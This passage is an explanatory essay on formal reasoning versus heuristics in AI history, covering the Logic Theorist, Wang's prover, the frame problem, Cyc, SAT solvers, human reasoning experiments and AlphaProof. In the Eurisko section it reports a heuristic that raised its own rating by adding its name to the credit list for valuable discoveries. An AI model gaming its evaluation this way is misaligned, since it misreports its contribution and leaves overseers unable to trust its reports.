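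The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the target by replacing variables. One target was "if p implies not-p, then not-p". *Principia* has the axiom "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with "not-p" gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". The book defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" means "p implies not-p", which completes the proof. If no substitution worked, the program looked for another statement that would lead to the theorem and tried to prove that instead. It stopped after a limited amount of work, so it could fail on a theorem that had a proof.

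Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in 1957 that their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) describes running the 1956 version, most likely for the first time on a computer. After repairs, including one to a fault that made it loop forever, it proved 40 of the 52. A 1963 version proved 33 and gave questionable proofs of two more, one of which used a rule that is invalid in general. A program that writes proofs can make logical mistakes, so an independent proof checker is useful.

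In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the same kind of theorem that used no heuristics. Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, describes rules that remove one logical connective at a time. Each line of a proof contains an arrow, and means that if everything to the left is true, at least one statement to the right is true. Here is the proof that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false:

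not-(P or Q) → not-P

→ not-P, (P or Q)

P → (P or Q)

P → P, Q

A statement loses its "not" when it moves across the arrow, and an "or" on the right becomes a comma. The last line must be true because P is on both sides of the arrow. Since the rules only break the theorem into its own parts, the process always ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

The Logic Theorist had taken 12 minutes to prove this theorem. Wang's program took less than a quarter of a second, not counting reading and printing time. Measured the same way, it proved all 52 theorems in under half a minute, and more than 200 from the first five chapters in under three minutes. An improved program then proved 158 theorems from the next five chapters, which also involve "all", "some" and equality, in about four minutes.

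Hardware may explain part of the gap, because the two programs ran on different computers and most of the Logic Theorist's 14 failures came from running out of time or memory. But Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics by estimating that an automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove the theorem above. Wang objected that they had based this estimate on a particularly inefficient procedure.

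The programs also had different purposes. *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (Davis, 2011) notes that Wang's program received only the statements of the theorems and didn't try to prove them in Whitehead and Russell's style. Newell, Shaw and Simon had proposed their program as a model of human problem solving, and speed is a poor test of such a model. Wang's result shows that a machine didn't need heuristics to prove these theorems, but it doesn't show whether people need them.

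It is also unclear how far the result extends. Wang was surprised to find that all the theorems with "all" and "some" in those chapters belong to a class of statements that a procedure can always settle. No procedure can settle every statement of that logic, and Wang expected to need what he called strategies in harder subjects such as number theory. He also had little success in getting a machine to choose theorems worth proving. Another of his programs formed and tested about 14,000 statements in an hour and stored about 1,000 theorems, but too many of them were trivial.

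### Combinatorial explosion

If a program can make 10 different inferences at each step, there are 100 possible sequences of two steps and 10 billion of ten steps. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take almost three hours to check all the ten-step sequences and about three million years to check all the 20-step ones. This growth is called combinatorial explosion. In a 1973 review for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill named it as a main reason for AI's disappointing results.

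A heuristic can slow the growth by discarding unpromising inferences. If it leaves three at each step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps, which the same computer can check in an hour. But the heuristic may discard the inference that leads to the proof.

Wang had limited the search in another way, by changing the rules of inference. To prove a statement q, the Logic Theorist might look for a statement p such that both p and "p implies q" were already theorems or were easier to prove. There is no limit to how long or complicated p might be. Wang's rules never require guessing such a statement, but they don't allow lemmas, which are intermediate results that a proof can use repeatedly. Without lemmas, the shortest proofs of some theorems are enormously longer. Advanced mathematics depends heavily on lemmas, so the guesswork is hard to avoid there.

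### The frame problem and relevance

Everyday reasoning has a difficulty that *Principia* does not, because actions change some facts and leave others unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). Suppose someone plans to look up a friend's number and then call it. To prove that the plan will work, a program must show that the caller still has a telephone after looking up the number. This is obvious to people, but it doesn't follow from a description of what looking up a number does. The designer can add it as an axiom, but may need a similar axiom for every other fact that the action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there could be nearly 100,000 such axioms. The frame problem is how to represent what an action changes without also listing everything it doesn't.

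Logicians have largely solved this version of the problem. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that, under suitable assumptions, a designer can write one axiom for each fact that lists all the ways it can change. The program then infers that the fact stays the same in every other case, so 1,000 axioms are enough. However, the designer has to know all the ways each fact can change, and a telephone, for example, might stop working because of a storm, an unpaid bill or a cut cord.

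Dreyfus thought this difficulty had no solution of that kind. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he gave the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor can usually look only at things like the horse's age, its past results and the jockey, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A rule for picking winners would need further rules about when such facts matter, and these would have exceptions too. Dreyfus argued that people don't face this regress because their experience and involvement in a situation already make some things stand out as relevant. On his account, people follow rules as beginners but mostly see what to do without them once they become experts.

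His regress is a good objection to any attempt to write down common sense as a complete set of explicit rules. It applies to hand-written heuristics as well as axioms, since someone must also specify when to use each heuristic. But it doesn't rule out a machine that responds to what is relevant, because the machine might learn to do this from examples without anyone stating the rules.

Chess is a reason to be cautious about the argument from skill. Dreyfus emphasised that strong players notice promising areas of the board before they calculate, and he doubted that programs could play well without this ability. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have described human players correctly, but a machine could play at their level in another way. But chess is easy for a machine in one respect, because the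 rules and the position contain everything that can affect which moves are best.

### McDermott's change of mind

Drew McDermott of Yale had supported the logical programme and helped develop logics for everyday reasoning, but in 1987 he too criticised it, in *A Critique of Pure Reason*. The programme's supporters wanted to write down in logic what everyone knows about the ordinary world and work out later how programs would use it. McDermott argued that this could succeed only if a large part of ordinary thinking was deduction, and that very little of it is.

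If a car won't start and its headlights are dim, the driver can sensibly conclude that the battery is flat. The evidence doesn't prove this, because a loose cable could have the same effects. Planning doesn't require proof either. Someone can decide to drive to the airport without proving that they will get there, and deal with roadworks when they come to them.

Logicians had tried to allow for such conclusions with default rules, which hold unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Steve Hanks and McDermott found an awkward case in 1986. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. By default, facts stay the same from one moment to the next, so the gun should stay loaded and the man should die. But the default rules they examined also allowed a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. One fact fails to persist in each story, so counting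 exceptions doesn't favour the expected story.

Other researchers soon proposed repairs for this example. McDermott concluded more broadly that one can't work out what a system should know without also working out the program that will use the knowledge. The repairs don't really answer this, because the researchers already knew which conclusion they wanted and could adjust the logic until it gave that result.

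A supporter of formal reasoning could turn to probability. From suitable premises, a program can derive that a flat battery has an 80 percent chance of being the cause. That derivation is valid, but most of the judgement went into the premises, which list the possible causes and how common each one is. McDermott's argument is therefore strong against the idea that thinking is mostly deduction from common knowledge, but weaker against a machine that learns its premises in some other way and uses deduction to combine them.

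### From Eurisko to Cyc

Douglas Lenat's early programs relied on heuristics. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics for modifying and combining them, such as looking for a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. The program reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it stopped producing interesting results. Lenat concluded that it needed to invent new heuristics as well as new concepts, and he built Eurisko to do both.

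Eurisko was an early test of the idea behind the intelligence explosion, because it could improve its own rules for making improvements. Its best-known success came in a 1981 tournament of the game Traveller, in which each player designed a fleet of warships within a fixed budget. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships, while Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. A round of combat typically destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and five of the opponent's. At that rate the opponent would have none left after four rounds, while Eurisko would still have 36. Eurisko won the tournament, and won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules.

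Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40 percent. Every morning he had looked through the night's results and removed heuristics he thought were bad. One heuristic had gained a high rating by adding its own name to the list of those responsible for valuable discoveries. The results are hard to verify, since Lenat didn't publish the source code of either program, and a 1984 critique found his account of the earlier one too vague and inconsistent to reproduce. Still, by Lenat's own account, Eurisko's self-improvement slowed and stopped. It too ran out of new ideas, because its rules for finding heuristics were useful only a limited number of times.

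Lenat thought that people avoid this kind of exhaustion because they can draw analogies from a vast store of common sense. A doctor might think of surrounding an infection as an army surrounds an enemy. In 1984 he started Cyc to give a computer such a store. He planned for his staff to write down millions of ordinary facts and rules by hand, until the system knew enough to learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

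They wrote these assertions in CycL, a formal language that extends standard logic. They also divided the assertions into contexts, so that Cyc could contain both "vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire". General rules saved a lot of work. For example, 10,000 groups of animals and plants form about 50 million pairs, and the staff could have entered a statement like "no mouse is a moose" for almost every pair. Instead, they could enter the family tree of the groups and the single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to include the other.

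Using Cyc's knowledge was harder than storing it. A general theorem prover faces a combinatorial explosion when it can choose among millions of assertions at each step. Cyc's developers therefore added specialised reasoners with shortcuts for particular kinds of question, such as those about time or about which groups include which. Cyc had about 20 of these modules in 1994 and more than 1,000 by 2017. Although Cyc is the most famous attempt to build AGI on logic, it depended on heuristics to make its logic usable. Lenat doubted that an elegant theory of intelligence existed and believed that an intelligent program would have to be messy.

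In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu concluded that the project had failed, forty years after it began. By then Cyc had about 30 million assertions and had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, or about $7 per assertion and 15,000 assertions per person-year. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence or any prospect of it. Its known commercial uses relied on ordinary methods for expert systems and for combining databases, and it had no record on public benchmarks. In one of these uses, the Cleveland Clinic worked with a company called Lucid to find patients for clinical studies, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and Cyc was supposed to show the reasoning behind each selection.

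Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including explaining its reasoning, weighing arguments for and against a conclusion, and keeping track of what other people believe. They argued that Cyc had many abilities that language models lacked, and that it could trace its conclusions back to particular assertions. They proposed that Cyc check what a language model writes and that the model help translate ordinary text into CycL, and they didn't claim that Cyc was enough by itself.

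Much of this defence is compatible with Liu's verdict, because Cyc could give better explanations than a language model and still fall far short of general intelligence. But Lenat and Marcus illustrated Cyc's abilities mainly with examples from inside the project, so outsiders can't tell how often it succeeded. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) note in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that AI researchers still hope to build a comprehensive store of knowledge like the one Lenat planned.

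### Where logic succeeded

Logic did much better on problems that people could state completely. One is finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. This problem is NP-hard, but programs called satisfiability solvers can often handle industrial examples with millions of variables. Engineers use these solvers to look for errors in chip designs and software.

A solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the conditions then force, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses were responsible. Suppose that when A and C are both true, one condition requires B to be true and another requires it to be false. The solver has guessed that A is true, assigned 50 unrelated variables, and then guessed that C is true. A simple search might reach the same contradiction for each of the 2⁵⁰ combinations of values for the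 unrelated variables. A modern solver adds a new condition, that A and C are not both true, which rules out a quarter of all combinations of values for the full set of variables at once.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle an open problem. The problem was whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, yet the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. It produced a proof of about 200 terabytes, which a separate program can check.

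Solvers combine formal reasoning with heuristics, which choose the next variable to guess, often one involved in recent contradictions. A poor choice slows the search but can't make the answer wrong, because every new condition follows logically from the original ones. This resolves part of Wang's dispute with Newell, Shaw and Simon over the Logic Theorist, since heuristics can guide a search whose results are still certain. But someone has to turn the problem into variables and conditions first. The solver can't discover that the jockey has had a fight with the owner if nobody included a variable for it.

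### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a different explanation for the failures of hand-built AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that use more computation, mainly search and learning, overtake these systems in the long run. In chess, deep search beat programs with more human knowledge of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on what experts knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

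The reason is mostly economic. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a method that can use more computing power gets about a thousand times as much for the same money after 20 years. To grow at the same rate by hand, Cyc would have needed a thousand times as many staff, or staff who worked a thousand times as fast.

Sutton's advice counts against hand-written heuristics as much as against hand-written logic. People wrote the Automated Mathematician's 250 heuristics and Cyc's specialised reasoners, just as they wrote Cyc's axioms, and all of these grow only as fast as people can write them. The failure of logic-based AI is therefore not evidence in favour of hand-coded heuristics. A satisfiability solver works entirely by logic, and it fits Sutton's advice quite well because it is a general method of search.

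Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build only the methods that can find them. This supports part of each view of general intelligence, because a short learning algorithm could acquire a huge amount of content.

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* generalises from a handful of examples he chose, and the successful systems rely on human knowledge too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still design a network's structure and prepare its training data. Designers build an inductive bias into convolutional networks, for instance. The lesson is more convincing as a warning against coding knowledge by hand than as a claim that design doesn't matter.

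### What a failed project can show

A failed attempt makes it less likely that a design can work, but doesn't settle the question the way a success would. The drop is smaller if the attempt would probably have failed even with a workable design. If a design has a 50 percent chance of being workable, and 80 percent of first attempts at workable designs fail, then by Bayes' theorem one failed first attempt lowers the chance to about 44 percent. If a long, well-funded attempt at a workable design would fail only 30 percent of the time, its failure would lower the chance from 50 percent to about 23 percent.

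Early failures deserve little weight. Many researchers had given up on neural networks by the 1970s, for example, but the networks succeeded decades later with much more data and computing power. Cyc's failure is stronger evidence because the project lasted 40 years, during which computers became vastly faster. It counts most clearly against Lenat's prediction that a system with enough hand-written common sense would begin to learn the rest by itself. The objection that 30 million assertions were still too few has little force unless the person making it says how many would be enough.

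Cyc combined several ideas, so its failure doesn't show which of them was wrong. The fault could lie in the logical language, the entry of knowledge by hand, or the lack of an effective way to learn. The failure also doesn't favour the accumulated-content view over the simple-core view, because Cyc was itself an attempt to build intelligence from accumulated content. It gives almost no evidence about AIXI or the Gödel machine, which don't depend on hand-written common sense and have different obstacles. A system that learns from data and uses logic only to check its conclusions would avoid entering knowledge by hand, which took 2,000 person-years for Cyc.

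## Experiments on how people reason

People are the only general intelligence available to psychologists to study. Psychologists have tested how closely human thinking follows the rules of logic and probability, and critics of formal reasoning often cite the results. They argue that if people manage without much formal reasoning, a machine with general intelligence will have to think in a similar way.

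### Four cards and a rule

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to name the cards you must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the K or the 4 could break it. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, report that only five of the first 128 students got this right. Forty-six percent chose A and 4, and 33 percent chose A alone. Some insisted that the 7 was unnecessary even after they had turned it over and found an A.

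In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards showed a beer, a Coke, an age of 16 and an age of 22. The beer and the 16 correspond to the A and the 7. This time about 75 percent chose correctly, according to Nautilus.

The average effect is smaller but still large. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. The correct choice made up 19 percent of answers for abstract rules, 29 percent for rules about everyday facts (such as how people travel to a city), and 64 percent for rules about what people may or must do. These figures count only the four standard answers, so the true success rates are somewhat lower.

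The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because people given the abstract version must judge whether a rule is true, while those given the bar version take the rule for granted and look for who might be breaking it. *Rhyme or Reason* (Bayn, 2008) describes two competing explanations for the improvement. One is that evolution gave people a special ability to detect cheats, and the other is that a story helps them understand what the experimenter wants. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task.

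Whichever theory is right, someone who applied a general rule of logic would do equally well on both versions. Other tasks show the same dependence on content. Told that all students are readers and that some readers write essays, many people accept the conclusion that some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", though both arguments have the same invalid form.

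Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that language models also judged arguments partly by whether the conclusion was believable, so such effects don't require a human brain. The models, from the now-old generation of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, had learned from text written by people and may have picked up the bias from it.

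Choosing A and 4 may also be more sensible than it looks. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue in *Optimal data selection* that the most common choices are rational if people are weighing evidence for a hypothesis rather than trying to refute it. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 guests at a party ate the fish, and 50 of the guests fell ill. The hypothesis is that everyone who ate the fish fell ill, and the alternative is that eating the fish had no effect on who fell ill.

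Asking a healthy guest about the fish is like turning over the 7. If the fish was harmless, about 2 percent of healthy guests ate it, so the answer will almost always be no and reveal little. Asking an ill guest is like turning over the 4. If the hypothesis is true, 20 of the 50 ill guests, or 40 percent, ate the fish, compared with about 2 percent if the fish was harmless. Finding one ill guest who ate it therefore multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 20.

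This is a good defence of the habit, but it doesn't fully justify the answer. The rule in Wason's task is usually about the four cards on the table, and nobody can be sure it holds without checking the 7.

### Linda the bank teller

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested an even simpler rule. The probability that two things are both true can't be higher than the probability that one of them is:

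P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

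Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to a heuristic they called representativeness, in which people judge probability by resemblance. Linda doesn't resemble a typical bank teller, and adding feminism improves the match. The error was hard to remove. When the first option became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent still rated the second more likely. When asked which option to bet on for a $10 prize, 56 percent chose the wrong one. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error.

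Expertise in the subject didn't help either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank patients' possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. On average, 91 percent of the physicians ranked a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

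Gerd Gigerenzer objected that the problem lies in the word "probability", which in everyday speech can also mean that something is plausible or credible as a story. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that people can apply the mathematical rule without reading about Linda. Since listeners normally assume that what they hear is relevant, they look for a meaning of "probability" that makes the description matter. When 18 students in Munich explained the word as used in the problem, only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical.

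Hertwig and Gigerenzer then gave the description another purpose by first asking students how typical Linda was of each group. The share of students who broke the rule fell from 88 to 59 percent, and from 82 to 27 percent among those who thought aloud. In another version, 20 students imagined 200 women who fit the description and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of them broke the rule. Part of this improvement probably comes from asking for estimates, since error rates in earlier studies were about 30 percentage points lower when people estimated than when they ranked.

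Another suggestion is that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that this can't explain similar errors in experiments where each group sees only one of the two statements.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did not use the word "probability". Students chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was RGRRR and another was GRGRRR. The second contains the first, so it can't appear unless the first does too. Starting from any given roll, the first has a chance of about 0.8 percent and the second about 0.5 percent. But the second has a higher proportion of green, which makes it look more typical of the die, and 65 percent of the students who played for real money chose it.

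Wording therefore explains much of the Linda result but not all errors of this kind. Who is right about Linda matters less for the question of formal reasoning, because neither account has people deriving their answers formally. In Tversky and Kahneman's account they judge by resemblance, and in Gigerenzer's they work out what the speaker probably means. The frequency version also shows that people can follow the rule quite easily when the problem is put in a suitable form.

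### What chess masters remember

Errors show that people often don't use formal rules, but they reveal little about what experts use instead. Herbert Simon, who co-created the Logic Theorist, and William Chase studied this in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, who then tried to rebuild it from memory. In positions from real games, the master placed about 16 of roughly two dozen pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the others.

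The master didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as a single item. In the same year, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. Later experiments with more players found that masters have a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

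This is good evidence that human expertise in chess depends on a lot of stored content, and it fits Dreyfus's account of how strong players see a position. But the experiment measured players' memory, not how they choose moves. It also doesn't show that the learning process is complicated. A player who learns five patterns an hour could acquire 50,000 in 10,000 hours of study, and the same short learning rule might produce all of them.

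### When a simple rule beats regression

Heuristics can also be more accurate than a method that uses all the available information. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared simple rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical method, on 20 data sets. Each task was to decide which of two things scored higher on some measure. For example, one task used attendance and other clues to decide which of two schools had the higher dropout rate.

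The rule they called Take The Best ranks the clues by how often each one has given the right answer. It looks at the first clue on which the two schools differ and ignores the rest. Tallying counts how many clues favour each school and gives them equal weight. Regression calculates the set of weights that best fits the known cases. Czerlinski and her colleagues let each method learn from half of a data set, then tested it on that half and on the other half:

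| Method | Average clues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take The Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the known cases best, which it is designed to do. But some patterns in any small sample are due to chance, and regression adjusts its weights to those too, a problem called overfitting. Its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new cases. Take The Best has less freedom to adjust, and its accuracy fell by only four points.

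The gap of three points on new cases is modest, and the comparison reduced every clue to a yes or a no, which discards details that regression could have used. Ordinary regression is also a weak benchmark when data are scarce. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that Take The Best and tallying are equivalent to Bayesian methods with infinitely strong priors. Ordinary regression is at the other end of the same scale, with no prior preference. In their simulations, the methods that did best were between these extremes, using all the information but limiting the weight they gave it.

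The success of Take The Best therefore supports giving a reasoner with little data a strong inductive bias, but it doesn't justify ignoring information that takes no effort to use.

### Rationality with limited resources

In practice, using information takes time and effort. Simon based a theory of choice on this in the 1950s, and it became known as bounded rationality. A decision maker has limited time, knowledge and computing power, so it is unreasonable to judge their choices against those of an unlimited reasoner. Simon suggested that people often stop looking once they find an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing.

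Suppose someone selling a house receives one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and each week of waiting costs $2,000. The best policy is to accept the first offer of at least $280,000. With an offer of $280,000 in hand, the seller has a one in five chance of getting a better one the next week, by $10,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting is $2,000, which equals the cost. A real seller rarely knows these odds. Simon's seller starts with a price that seems reasonable and lowers it if nobody offers that much.

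Resource rationality turns this idea into an optimisation problem. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, define the best procedure for a limited mind roughly as

h* = arg max(h ∈ H) { E[u(h)] − E[cost(h)] }

where H is the set of procedures that the mind could carry out, u(h) is the value of what follows from using procedure h, and the cost covers the time and effort of running it. E stands for the expected value. Like AIXI's equation, this one picks whatever scores highest, but it chooses among procedures and charges for thinking.

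*One and Done?* (2014), by Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, explains why very little thinking can be enough. A driver has to choose between two roads, and everything she knows implies that the first is faster with probability 0.7. Calculating this exactly and taking the first road makes her right 70 percent of the time. Instead, she could imagine a single journey, which favours the first road with probability 0.7, and go by that. Her chance of being right is then

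0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If she imagines three journeys and goes with the majority, she picks the first road with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. She is then right with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 61 percent, which is about three percentage points higher than if she imagines only one journey.

If being right is worth $1, the exact calculation is worth 12 cents more than a single imagined journey, so the imagined journey is the better choice whenever the calculation costs over 12 cents more. If being right is worth $100, the calculation is worth up to $12 extra. A computer that makes the calculation a thousand times cheaper could also reverse the result, even when being right is worth only $1. The best procedure depends on the stakes and the cost of computation, so a heuristic that suits a person may not suit a machine.

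A researcher who uses resource rationality to explain human behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes. The theory is therefore informative only when there is independent evidence for those assumptions. Finding the best procedure may also be harder than solving the original problem. Evolution and learning could gradually find good procedures, but not necessarily the best one.

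### Is formal reasoning a separate faculty?

Perhaps people have a distinct capacity for formal reasoning but seldom use it. Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene looked for signs of such a capacity in *Origins of the Brain Networks for Advanced Mathematics in Expert Mathematicians* (2016). They scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics. During the scans, the participants listened to statements about advanced mathematics and general knowledge, such as history, and judged whether each was true, false or meaningless.

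In the mathematicians, the mathematical statements activated areas at the sides and front of the brain that also respond to numbers and simple arithmetic, and that barely overlap with the areas that process language. The result was similar for algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. In a 2025 preprint, Hope Kean and colleagues extended this separation to logic. They reported that logic puzzles did not engage the brain's language network, and that people with severe language loss after brain damage could still solve them.

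Brain areas can be separate from language without forming a faculty of formal reasoning. Some of the areas that Amalric and Dehaene identified are in or near regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. In 2011, Jérôme Prado, Angad Chadha and James Booth combined 28 imaging studies of deduction and found that different types of argument relied on partly different areas, which is evidence against a single centre for logic. The mathematicians in Amalric and Dehaene's study had only about four seconds to think about each statement after hearing it, so they were making quick expert judgements and had no time to write out a proof.

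Behavioural experiments suggest that people don't always use the reasoning abilities they have. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises a theory of Wason's selection task by Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, in which people choose the cards that match the rule when they rely on intuition, and possible counterexamples when they deliberate. Deliberation is unreliable too. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than half of the academic mathematicians tested solved an abstract version of the task. These mathematicians can follow a proof, but they don't automatically apply the same logic to an unfamiliar puzzle.

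### From human practice to any intelligence

People rely on heuristics, so a general intelligence can work that way, but this doesn't show that every general intelligence must. All known general intelligences also share traits, such as having a liver, that a machine wouldn't need.

Even the first claim needs a qualification, because people also reason formally. They prove theorems, keep accounts and check one another's arguments, often with pen and paper, and modern science would be impossible without this. Human history therefore shows that heuristics are enough when people can add some formal reasoning where it matters. It is less clear how far heuristics alone would get anyone.

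An argument that heuristics are necessary has to start from limited resources. An AGI must act in limited time and with finite computation. Some of its problems will be too large to solve by any exact method within those limits, as the NP-hardness of inference suggests. It must then either give up or use a method without a guarantee. People deal with such problems constantly, so a system that always gave up on them would not have general intelligence.

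This argument is fairly strong, but it implies only that an AGI needs some heuristics, not that it needs many or that they must be human ones. The AGI could still use formal reasoning extensively. It could find a promising answer with heuristics and then prove it correct, as satisfiability solvers do, or prove in advance how large an error a heuristic can make. But the premise about resources rules out an agent that acts only after proving which action is best.

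Human heuristics also reflect limits that machines may not share. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Griffiths lists three: people have short lives, they have only the computing power of one brain, and they can't copy what they know directly into another brain. So they must learn from few examples, use their computing power efficiently and teach through language. A machine can train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, run on additional processors and pass on everything it has learned by copying a file. It would still have limits, but the best heuristics for those limits could be very different from the ones psychologists have found in people.

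## Current AI systems that do mathematics

A satisfiability solver guesses with heuristics and uses logic to verify the answer, but someone must first express the problem in true-or-false variables. In newer systems, which cover much of mathematics, a neural network similarly proposes the steps of a proof and a proof assistant checks them. Few other working AI systems rely so heavily on formal reasoning, so these systems are a good test of how much formal checking contributes and whether skill in mathematics carries over to anything else.

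### How AlphaProof works

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described the design in *Nature* in November 2025. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what is left to prove. Suppose the theorem is that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The tactic "induction" replaces it with two goals, the first of which is the trivial case n = 0. The second is to show that if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then the first n + 1 add up to (n + 1)². The next odd number is 2n + 1, so one tactic can turn this goal into n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², and another can prove that equation by algebra.

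A system that learns by practice needs many problems, but people had written few in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the model turned about one million problems into 80 million formal statements, with several translations of each problem. A wrong translation is still a mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could practise on it by trying both to prove and to disprove it.

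The network that searches for proofs has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It trained first on 300 billion tokens, then on 300,000 pairs of a goal and a tactic that works on it. Given a new goal, it suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains.

In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a much smaller open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search. The search grows a tree of goals. It repeatedly picks a promising goal, uses the network to propose tactics, and runs them in Lean, which rejects the invalid ones. It then updates its estimates for the goals higher up the tree. To prove a goal, the search needs only one tactic that works, but if that tactic leaves two goals, it must prove both, which it can do separately. In the example, the proof takes four steps, but its longest branch has only three: the induction, the rewriting and the algebra.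 The reward is minus the length of the longest branch, here −3, so training favors short proofs and tactics that split a problem into independent parts.

Each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data, which helps the network prove harder theorems. Kripner and Straka's system spends less time on theorems that the network always or never proves, because the network learns most from those it proves only sometimes. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also uses what *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as test-time reinforcement learning. It generates variants of the problem and trains on them until it can solve the original, much as a person might first try an easier special case.

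### From formal proofs to ordinary language

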